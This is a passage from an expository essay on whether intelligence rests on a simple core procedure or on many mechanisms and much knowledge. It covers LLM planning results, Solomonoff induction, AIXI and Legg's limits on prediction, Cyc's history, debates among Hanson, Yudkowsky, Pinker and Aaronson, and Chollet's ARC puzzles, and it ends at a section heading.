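Conclusions from 2022 or 2024 that language models can't plan are therefore out of date. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini did only slightly worse with random names, which suggests that it relies much less on familiar words than earlier models did. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone, but on the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names.

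The language models compare less favourably in other ways. They needed large clusters of graphics processors, whereas the classical planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds. Performance also varied by problem type. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the required stacks from there, a trick that works only for that type of problem. Corrêa and colleagues found a mixture of such tricks and general methods. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning serves as a working memory for something like depth-first search, though summaries of a model's reasoning are only indirect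 evidence of how the network reaches its answer.

A language model can also write the heuristic and leave the search to a classical planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote 25 heuristics for each of eight problem types, and the one that solved the most training problems of each type was kept. With these heuristics, a slow planner written in Python for teaching solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 120 without a heuristic. The best traditional heuristic in Fast Downward, a much faster and more polished planner, solved 324. Generating all the heuristics cost about six dollars. The one for Blocksworld just adds one for each misplaced block, plus two for every block on top of it.

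These heuristics can overestimate, so the plans may be longer than necessary. To guarantee the shortest plan, Pereira and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible, which Lean's checker then verified. For lifts that carry passengers between floors, the heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number on board who haven't reached their floor, and F is the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, each passenger on board has to leave, and the lift has to move to each remaining floor. If two people on the third floor want to go to the fifth and the lift is on the first, h is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, which is exactly the length of the best plan.

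With these heuristics, A* solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading general planner that also guarantees the shortest plan. On 270 problems of three new types, A* solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. These types had not been public before the experiment, so the language model couldn't have seen published heuristics for them.

Each of the thirteen problem types needed its own heuristic, as the many-mechanisms view would predict, and these specialised heuristics beat a strong general one. But the same short search used all thirteen, and the ones that Pereira and colleagues explain rest on principles a reader can follow in a few minutes. Finding the heuristics was the hard part, and the planner relied on a very large trained network to do it.

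## Predicting and acting in any computable world

Theorem provers need someone to supply the facts, and most planners need a map or a list of actions. MuZero learns its own model, but only of one game at a time. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff devised a method that learns to predict any sequence a computer can generate, without information about its source. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to this method to define the idealised agent AIXI. Both can be written in a line or two of mathematics, so they look like the best case for the simple-core view, but no computer can run either of them.

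### Every program is a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction represents everything an observer has seen as a string of zeros and ones. This loses little generality, because we can rephrase most questions about evidence as questions about what comes next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues this with examples such as tomorrow's weather and the colour of the next raven.

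Every program that prints such a string counts as a hypothesis about the source. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the probability of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. When a new symbol arrives, the observer discards every program that printed something else, and the weights of the remaining programs determine the next prediction.

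Suppose a language had only four programs, and the observed sequence begins 1110.

| Output | Length | Starting weight | First mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 … | 3 bits | 8/64 | Fourth symbol |
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 … | 4 bits | 4/64 | Second symbol |
| 1 1 0 1 1 0 … | 5 bits | 2/64 | Third symbol |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 … | 6 bits | 1/64 | None so far |

After the first 1, all four programs remain, with a total weight of 15/64. Those that print another 1 next have a combined weight of 11/64, so the probability of a second 1 is 11/15 (73 per cent). The second 1 eliminates the alternating program and raises the probability of another 1 to 9/11 (82 per cent), and the third raises it to 8/9 (89 per cent). The next bit is a 0, which eliminates every program except the longest.

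The general formula is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1) / M(x). This is Bayes' theorem with a particular choice of starting probabilities. To show how the weights work, Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares a one-line program that prints 1 forever with a program for the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long and so start with a far smaller weight.

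If a program of K bits generates the sequence and the observer always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it, the observer will make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so after n mistakes at most 2^(−n) is left. But the true program is never eliminated, so its weight of 2^(−K) always remains, and n can't exceed K. For example, a sequence generated by a 500-bit program causes at most 500 mistakes.

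In 1978, Solomonoff proved a similar result for sources that involve chance:

Σ S_t ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here μ is the true probability distribution, K(μ) is its description length, and S_t is the expected squared difference between the predicted and the true probability at step t. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the values of S_t add up to at most 347 over an infinite sequence. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore below 35,000.

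Taking a weighted average of every surviving program's predictions gives a much stronger guarantee than following the most probable program. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the two, using slightly different measures of error. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million, the total error is at most 14 for the weighted average and at most 21 million for always following the program that is currently most probable. The second method often does much better than its bound, but in some cases its error does grow in this way.

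### Adding actions and rewards

AIXI extends this to an agent that acts. At each step it chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its rule for choosing the action at step k is

a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ over e_k … max over a_m of Σ over e_m of [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, but each program q now stands for a possible world that receives actions and returns percepts. The sum includes only the worlds that would return everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular sequence of future percepts. The brackets contain the total reward from now until the last step, m. Each remaining Σ adds up the results for all the percepts the agent might receive, and each max selects the action with the best result, as in Bellman's equation.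 "Arg max" gives the best action instead of its value.

Suppose an agent has two levers, and only two possible worlds fit its experience. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds. The right lever always gives 0 in the first world, which has two thirds of the weight, and 1 in the second. With one pull remaining, the left lever is better, because the right lever gives only a third on average. With three pulls remaining, choosing the left lever every time gives a total of 1.5. Trying the right lever first gives a total of 3 in the second world and 1 in the first, where the agent switches to the left lever after one pull, so the average is 1.67. AIXI therefore tries the right lever if it has enough time left to benefit from what it learns, although its equation has no separate term for exploration.

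Neither M nor AIXI is computable. To find M(x) exactly, we would have to know which programs will eventually print the next symbol, and no procedure can determine this for every program. We can approximate M from below by running more programs for longer, but we can't tell how far the estimate is from the true value. AIXI also has to compare possible futures. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, there are about a trillion futures twenty steps ahead.

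The equations are short because the phrase "every program" is short, but it refers to an infinite set. This is why Ngo refused to count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence. AIXI therefore supports only the weak claim, which ignores how much computation a procedure takes.

The equation also places the agent outside the world it models. Every world in the sum is computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them can contain AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that some of the suspected failures occur in a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) builds a more optimistic theory on the same kind of self-prediction, in which agents learn about themselves as parts of the world. Both works make the theory less compact than the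 original equation.

### A sequence for every predictor

Solomonoff's method has no equally elegant counterpart that computers can run, at least if the counterpart has to learn every computable sequence. Legg (2006) proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, even for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. He defined a predictor as a program that reads the symbols so far and always produces a guess about the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

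For any such predictor P, we can write a program Q that works as follows:

1. Run P before any symbols have appeared, and print the opposite of its guess.
2. Run P on everything printed so far, and print the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

P is wrong about every symbol that Q prints. Q contains only P and a few extra lines, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than P.

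If a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards guesses that the latest symbol will repeat, Q prints 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. We could easily add a rule for this simple alternating pattern, but the improved predictor would have an opposite sequence of its own, and so would every later version.

Now suppose that P learns every sequence whose shortest program has at most n bits. P doesn't learn the output of Q, so the shortest program for that output must have more than n bits. Q is at most a fixed number of bits, c, longer than the shortest version of P, so

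K(P) > n − c

A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must therefore be about as complex itself. Legg also proved that such a predictor needn't be much more complex. His example stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough symbols, ignores the rest, and predicts using one that matches the data. Someone has to build h into the predictor, because no algorithm can compute it for every n.

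These predictors exist, but mathematicians can't find the most powerful ones by proof. If they could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and print that predictor. The predictor would have a short description, which contradicts the theorem when n is large. Legg estimated that the limit is around n = 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of language and proof system. That is 125 bytes, about a third of the length of the shortest version of leanTAP. He concluded that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

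Another result in the same paper makes it much harder to apply this conclusion to intelligence. A single short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate quickly enough to reach the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, from some point on. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and keeps those whose output matches the data and extends beyond it. It then predicts the next symbol given by the first of these programs in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the remaining programs include the true one, and any wrong ones ahead of it have been ruled out.

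The result would still hold if the limit were 2^(2^n) instead of 2^n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to generate. Each of them repeatedly exceeds the 2^n limit, which at the hundredth symbol is about 40,000 years of computation at 10^18 steps per second.

The short predictor is also extremely slow and could need about 10^30 steps after only fifty symbols. If we require the predictor to run as fast as the sequence can be computed, Legg's construction works again, because Q takes only slightly longer than P. He noted that the theorem carries over to measures of complexity that include time. But under such a measure, a short predictor can count as complex because it is slow. The theorem doesn't determine how long a fast predictor has to be, and Legg thought that limiting both the sequences and the predictors would make the problem much harder.

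### Adversaries, ciphers and learned knowledge

Nothing we know of in nature behaves like Legg's hardest sequences. Simulating another day of weather doesn't take a computer twice as many steps as simulating all the previous days together. We can't rule out physical processes that no computer could simulate in a reasonable time, but people haven't needed to predict such processes to do physics or find their way home.

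Weaker adversaries are common. A spammer with a copy of an email filter can change a message until the filter accepts it, which is a small-scale version of Legg's construction. Every predictor, however long its program is, is vulnerable to someone who can run a copy of it and react to its guesses. The filter's owner can respond by keeping it secret or retraining it, whether the filter is simple or complex.

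Encryption is a harder test. A stream cipher turns a secret key of, say, 256 bits into a long sequence that looks random. A short program generates this sequence quickly, so Legg's short predictor would learn it eventually, but there are about 10^77 possible keys, and for a good cipher nobody knows a practical alternative to trying them all. A more elaborate predictor would do no better unless it contained the key. These sequences make universal prediction impractical, but they aren't evidence for the many-mechanisms view, because human intelligence can't predict them either.

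In ordinary cases, a simple program can learn to predict a sequence far more complex than itself, because the data supplies the missing complexity. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition takes only a few lines of code, yet it can learn a repeating block of a billion random bits once it has seen the block. More data doesn't help with Legg's hardest sequences, because his proof holds even when the predictor has unlimited data from the sequence itself.

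The description length in Legg's theorem also includes everything in a finished predictor, even its learned numbers. A short training program and a large collection of human writing can therefore produce a predictor with a very long description, even though nobody designed that complexity. Self-play adds much less complexity in this sense, since AlphaGo Zero's finished network has a short description. The theorem therefore limits how short a powerful predictor can be when we include its knowledge, but a short core procedure could still acquire most of that knowledge from the world.

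### The best algorithm, after an enormous delay

Solomonoff's idea of weighting programs by length also leads to algorithms that computers can run in principle. The first was Levin search, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973 (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the available time, and checks their answers until one is correct.

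If some program p finds and checks the answer in t steps, Levin search takes at most 2^(ℓ(p)) × t steps, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. This factor stays the same as the problem grows, so for large enough problems Levin search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that program. But for a program of 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, the factor is about 10^30.

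Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced this huge multiplier with a factor of five and a huge constant. His algorithm divides its time among three tasks. It spends 10 per cent on listing all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit. Another 10 per cent goes on calculating these limits for the case at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes on running the program with the lowest limit found so far, for one step, then two, four, eight and so on, until it finishes. For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

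5 × t_p(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c

where t_p(x) is the time limit of p on the input x, and neither d nor c depends on x. Most of c is the time needed to find the proof, which doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. A proof of 1,000 bits, far too short for most interesting programs, already makes c larger than 10^300 steps. Chedid states a bound without any such exponential term for a variant of the algorithm. That would be a remarkable improvement, since a blind search through proofs normally takes exponential time, and it needs independent confirmation.

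Hutter concluded from his result that the fastest program for a problem is also among the shortest that provably solve it. A longer program can save some fixed number of steps, but its running time can't grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. So even the strong claim that the best procedure is simple is true if we ignore constants and consider only arbitrarily large problems. But on problems of realistic size, a longer program may finish in a second when the shorter one would take the lifetime of the universe. The two views disagree almost entirely about the constants that this kind of theorem ignores.

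By Blum's speed-up theorem, some problems have no best program, even for large inputs. For any computable speed-up chosen in advance, such as from 2^t steps to t steps, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by one that is faster by at least this much on all but finitely many inputs. This doesn't contradict Hutter's result, because he compares his algorithm only with programs that have a proof of correctness and a provable time limit.

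### The language behind the weights

A program's length depends on the programming language, so Solomonoff's weights do too. This matters little for prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter constructed a language that gives a large weight to a world that behaves like the ordinary mixture of worlds as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as always pulling the left lever. If the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero forever. While the agent follows the policy, its observations fit this world as well as they fit the ordinary mixture, so this world never loses any weight. The agent could discover that the punishment isn't real only by deviating from the policy, and it won't do that unless it expects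 almost no reward from following it. This prior, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish.

In another of their examples, only the agent's first m steps count, and every program begins with m bits that scramble its actions. All possible scramblings have equal weight, so all actions do equally well on average, and AIXI ranks all policies equally.

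These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, including foolish ones. They also examined a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds, with more weight on simpler ones. By changing the language used to measure simplicity, they could bring AIXI's score close to the minimum and that of any computable policy close to the maximum.

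Leike and Hutter acknowledge that at least some of these languages are unnatural, and nobody would arrive at the dogmatic prior by choosing Python in advance. We could require the language to have a short interpreter in some standard language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that we would still have to choose the standard language. Making the agent explore more than its equation specifies also helps. Both repairs add to the one-line theory, and a sensible choice of language is a kind of knowledge about the world. Bennett's argument that simplicity depends on the interpreter is therefore stronger for agents than for passive predictors.

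Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, questions whether a universal method is possible even for prediction. He distinguishes a method that does almost as well as someone who knows the true source from one that does almost as well as every rival method. He starts from Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument, which defeats any computable candidate in much the same way as Legg's program Q. Solomonoff's method avoids this argument because it isn't computable, though a computer can approximate it from below. Sterkenburg concludes that this doesn't work, because a similar diagonal argument applies to methods of that kind.

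Sterkenburg also denies that Solomonoff's theory justifies preferring simple hypotheses. The bound that Legg and colleagues give for the weighted average supports him, because it holds for any positive starting weights. If the true source has a starting weight of w, the total error is at most ln(1/w), whether or not its program is short. This assumes that the true source is on the list. Some preference for simplicity is still unavoidable, since the weights of infinitely many programs can total at most 1 only if nearly all long programs get very little. But whoever chooses the language largely decides which programs get more.

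The no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready appear to rule out any general method of learning. Suppose all binary sequences are equally likely. After any three symbols, the next is a 1 in half of the sequences that begin with those three. Every predictor is therefore right half the time on average, whether it predicts that patterns will continue, predicts that they will break, or guesses at random.

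Rathmanner and Hutter think the conflict with Solomonoff's method is only apparent. If all sequences are equally likely, the world is a series of coin tosses. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, and we evidently don't live in one. Solomonoff's weights favour sequences with patterns, which makes learning possible.

This reply is convincing, but a general method still needs patterns that many problems share. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence that real problems share a bias towards simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models were more likely to generate sequences with short descriptions. If such regularities are common, one procedure can exploit them in many fields.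 This supports the simple-core view, but it doesn't show that the best such procedure is short.

### What the approximations achieved

AIXItl, Hutter's first computable version of AIXI, considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps. It does at least as well as any other agent within those limits, by a standard that requires proofs of how good each program is. But each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, too many to run even when programs are limited to a few hundred bits. In 2006, Jan Poland and Hutter produced a version that did run, which Legg describes as a drastic reduction. It learned to play simple two-player games with two options per player, looking eight rounds ahead.

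MC-AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in its full form in 2011, was much more capable. It replaces the set of all programs with a set of decision trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in Solomonoff's method. If the trees can look back ten bits, there are more than 10^180 of them, but a technique called context tree weighting calculates the exact weighted average of their predictions without listing them. MC-AIXI also replaces the full comparison of futures with a search that samples promising ones, much like AlphaZero's.

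Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, plot results for seven tasks, including noughts and crosses, a small maze, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman. The same agent learned all of them from experience alone, with up to a million rounds of practice. It came close to the best possible reward on most of the small tasks but fell well short in Pacman, where it could see only part of the maze. There it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points.

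MC-AIXI is modest evidence that a short, general procedure can learn quite different tasks with practical amounts of computation, though it loses most of AIXI's generality in the process. Its trees can represent any pattern that depends on a limited stretch of recent history, but not, for example, a rule that requires counting without limit. Veness and colleagues also chose how much recent history the trees could use and how to encode each game as bits, so the setup included some knowledge of the tasks.

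More recent work replaces the trees with a neural network. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated training data by running random programs, so that the data would include every kind of computable pattern and short programs would be the most common. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks. The procedure for generating the data is nearly as short as Solomonoff's formula, but the network can learn only from programs that finish in a reasonable time.

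## How much of ability is procedure and how much is knowledge

Someone could accept that a simple core procedure exists but object that it explains very little, because most ability lies in knowledge. A traveller with a perfect planning method couldn't get home without a timetable, a map or any idea of how tickets work, whereas one who knew the town well could manage with a clumsy method.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) turned this objection into a programme for AI research. Edward Feigenbaum had helped create the first expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. Douglas Lenat had written EURISKO, the program that could modify its own heuristics. Their "knowledge principle" holds that a system does a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. They thought only a small part of such knowledge could be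 generalised to other fields without losing most of its power.

### Forty-three million molecules

Their main example was Dendral, a program from Stanford that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. The formula C20H43N gives the number of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms in a molecule but not how they are joined. Each kind of chemical knowledge reduced the number of structures Dendral had to consider.

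| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

The second, third and fourth kinds of knowledge together reduce the number by a factor of about 40. The last kind, rules for reading how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field, reduces it by a further factor of a million. The contributions might look different if the kinds of knowledge were added in another order, and the results were not this clear for every problem. But by talking to chemists, Dendral's developers achieved a gain that blind search could have matched only on a computer about 43 million times as fast.

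The reasoning in such programs was very simple. Mycin, which gave medical advice, started from a possible conclusion and tried every rule that might support it. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that about twice as many brought a program most of the way to expert level.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed a bolder hypothesis, "Knowledge is All There Is". It holds that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated reasoning method that researchers have yet to discover, because deduction, induction and analogy were already understood well enough. On this view, strategies for choosing among them are just more knowledge, which a standard program can look up and apply. Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked the hope for "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought" and accused their colleagues of physics envy fifteen years before Yudkowsky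 did. But they agreed with the simple-core view that the core procedure is simple, though they thought the power came from knowledge instead.

Whether their hypothesis holds depends partly on what counts as knowledge. If every strategy does, the remaining procedure will be simple whatever the strategies are like. This is less of a problem for the schedules that determine which strategy the theorem prover E tries, because a short rule can generate them from test results. But a thousand hand-written strategies with nothing in common would be what the many-mechanisms view predicts, even if someone stored them in a database and called them facts.

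### What happened to Cyc

Expert systems failed outside their own field. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that people avoid such mistakes by falling back on more general knowledge, or on analogies with distant subjects, and that a program would need the same breadth. Lenat had started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply this general knowledge by having people write common sense in a logical language. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as "You have to be awake to eat", and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because their authors assume that readers know them.

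In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to need fewer than a million frames, which are structured entries about a concept. One estimate was 30 frames for each of 30,000 encyclopedia articles, or 900,000 in total. Another, from Marvin Minsky, was 800,000, based on people storing four lasting memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They predicted that the program could then learn faster by reading than from people typing in facts, and that it would make its own discoveries once it had caught up with human knowledge. They insisted that learning couldn't supply the first million entries, because a program that knows very little also learns very slowly.

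Cyc never reached the expected takeoff, and people still had to fill it by hand. According to Yuxi Liu's historical essay, excerpted by Tsai (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, the project grew to about 30 million assertions and used 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, which was ten times the labour and four times the money in the forecast, before inflation. Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described its move into commercial use, and Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for its help.

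Cyc's admirers disagree about what went wrong. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it a magnificent experiment that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, argues that machines still have to represent and reason about common sense, even if nobody ever uses Cyc to do it. On either view, Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against one way of storing knowledge than against the claim that knowledge matters.

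Language models have since made it clearer that Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong in 1987 to reject learning as an effective way to begin. The models acquired a great deal of common sense from text without a hand-written seed. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of their field. But these networks also hold an enormous amount of knowledge, as the knowledge principle predicts.

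Cyc's reasoning component fits their view less well. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus reported that it had grown to include more than a thousand specialised reasoners, because general-purpose logical deduction over so many facts was too slow. In this case, the amount of knowledge itself created the need for many mechanisms. A method that works on thirty facts may be too slow on thirty million, and Cyc's engineers found no short, general replacement.

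### Hanson's lesson and Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson defended Lenat's approach in a blog post called *I Heart CYC*. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, but Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from it that architecture, the design of the reasoning system, is overrated, and that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable. He thought researchers were too ready to start from scratch when they could have been building up shared content.

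The balance between procedure and knowledge affects how suddenly AI could advance. If ability depends mostly on knowledge, a small group with a clever design would still have to acquire what everyone else knows, so it would be unlikely to overtake the rest of the world quickly.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a meaningless string and see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check small sets of statements for consistency, but he thought nothing else in it would qualify as knowledge of the real world. A statement such as "apples are fruit" seems meaningful to us because we know about apples, but Cyc had only two labels and a link between them. He added that Cyc also lacked whole parts of thinking, including reasoning with probabilities,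 perceiving and acting.

The renaming test is a good one, and Corrêa and colleagues later used a version of it on language models. But it is a little unfair to Cyc. Valid deductions stay valid when the names change, so Cyc would derive the same conclusions with meaningless labels. Deep Blue has an advantage because the rules of chess are all there is to know about its pieces, whereas a few hundred statements about apples leave out nearly everything about them. The reply is a strong objection to the kind of content Cyc has, but it doesn't show that content in general matters less than architecture.

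Yudkowsky had better evidence nine years later, when AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Hanson's view would have led us to expect the opposite, at least in Go. But a program with the rules of Go can generate as many games as it needs, and every game gives it reliable information. Self-play can't teach it a bus timetable or which proteins a drug binds to.

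Progress need not be gradual just because knowledge is important. A person needs years to learn what a chemist knows, but a program with that knowledge can be copied in minutes. If a program can acquire knowledge by running a learning procedure on available data, the group with the better procedure may also obtain most of the knowledge.

### Pinker's gadgets and Aaronson's computer

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of an all-purpose algorithm in an essay published with a reply from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is clever, for example, depends on whether the player wants to win or lose, and can also depend on whether the game follows professional or college rules. He concludes that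 there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we should expect "better and better gadgets" rather than a "wonder algorithm".

Pinker's conclusion doesn't follow. In Bellman's equation, the rewards represent the goal and the probabilities represent the environment, and we can change both without changing the equation. In his own definition, Pinker mentions laws that hold everywhere, those of logic, cause and effect, and statistics. He could more plausibly claim that efficient planning needs different shortcuts for different problems. The planning results partly support that claim, since a separate heuristic for each type of problem beat a strong general one.

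Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead, he offered a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If the brain is a kind of computer, such an AI is possible in principle, since a program could simulate each of Einstein's neurons.

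Pinker answered that a thousandfold speed-up achieves little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. That is true of blind search. A thousand is about 2^10, so a computer a thousand times faster can search theories only ten bits longer in the same time. But as Aaronson pointed out, the simulated Einstein has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. Pinker's stronger objection is that science also depends on experiments, and particle accelerators and clinical trials don't run faster because the scientists think faster.

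Even if Aaronson is right in this exchange, his argument gives little support to the view that intelligence has a simple core. He defends the possibility of a very capable mind, which someone who thinks intelligence depends on many mechanisms can also accept. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain, for example, could be a powerful general intelligence and still have no short description.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, on Aaronson's blog, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, a bundle of abilities that exists only in our imagination. Aaronson's second reply, which is more useful here, asked what a nineteenth-century sceptic would have made of one device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. A general-purpose computer does all of these, so a sceptic who said that nothing connects them would have been wrong.

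A computer's core procedure is simple: it fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next. But a computer does nothing useful without programs, and someone had to write separate ones for music, the calendar and calculations. The analogy supports both generality and the knowledge principle. If minds are like this, Pinker is wrong to say that no general mechanism exists, and Hanson is right that most of the work lies outside that mechanism.

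### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The computer analogy leaves out learning. The AI researcher François Chollet puts it at the centre of his definition of intelligence. Skill is how well a system does at a task, and a programmer can give a system any amount of skill at chess by building it in. Intelligence, in his *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If we leave out the weights and averages over many tasks, his formula for a given level of skill is roughly

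intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever is built into the system that helps with the task, and experience is the relevant information the system received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. Chollet defines all three in terms of description length, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and each starts with priors of 0.1. If one needed experience of 0.3 and the other 1.1, their scores are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The first is three times as intelligent by this measure, although a test of the finished skill alone would not distinguish them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, explains efficiency more loosely as learning from few examples, coping with moderate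 changes without much retraining, reusing earlier knowledge and needing less computation.

Pinker had a related complaint about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It trained on half a trillion words, which he estimated to be 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In an invented example, the first grids contain several grey shapes, and the second grids are the same except that the largest shape is red. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct. The rules use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a new rule, so remembering old answers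 shouldn't help.

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet said that ordinary people who tried the puzzles scored about 85 per cent on average. Patel mentioned that a language model with only 240 million parameters had reached 35 per cent. Chollet replied that the model had practised on millions of generated puzzles, and that it also adjusted its parameters to each test puzzle before answering. Without this adjustment it scored one or two per cent. The procedure for adapting therefore accounted for nearly all of the score, but only in a network that had already practised a great deal. Chollet also said that reasoning needs memory, because building a new solution takes pieces of old ones.

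ARC-AGI-1 measures adaptability imperfectly. Many entries to a 2020 contest relied on brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and together the entries solved 49 per cent of the test's hidden puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Chollet later said that people don't appreciate how simple the test was. He thinks passing it shows only that a system has some ability to handle unfamiliar situations, while failing it shows a near-total lack of that ability.

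### How little can solve a puzzle

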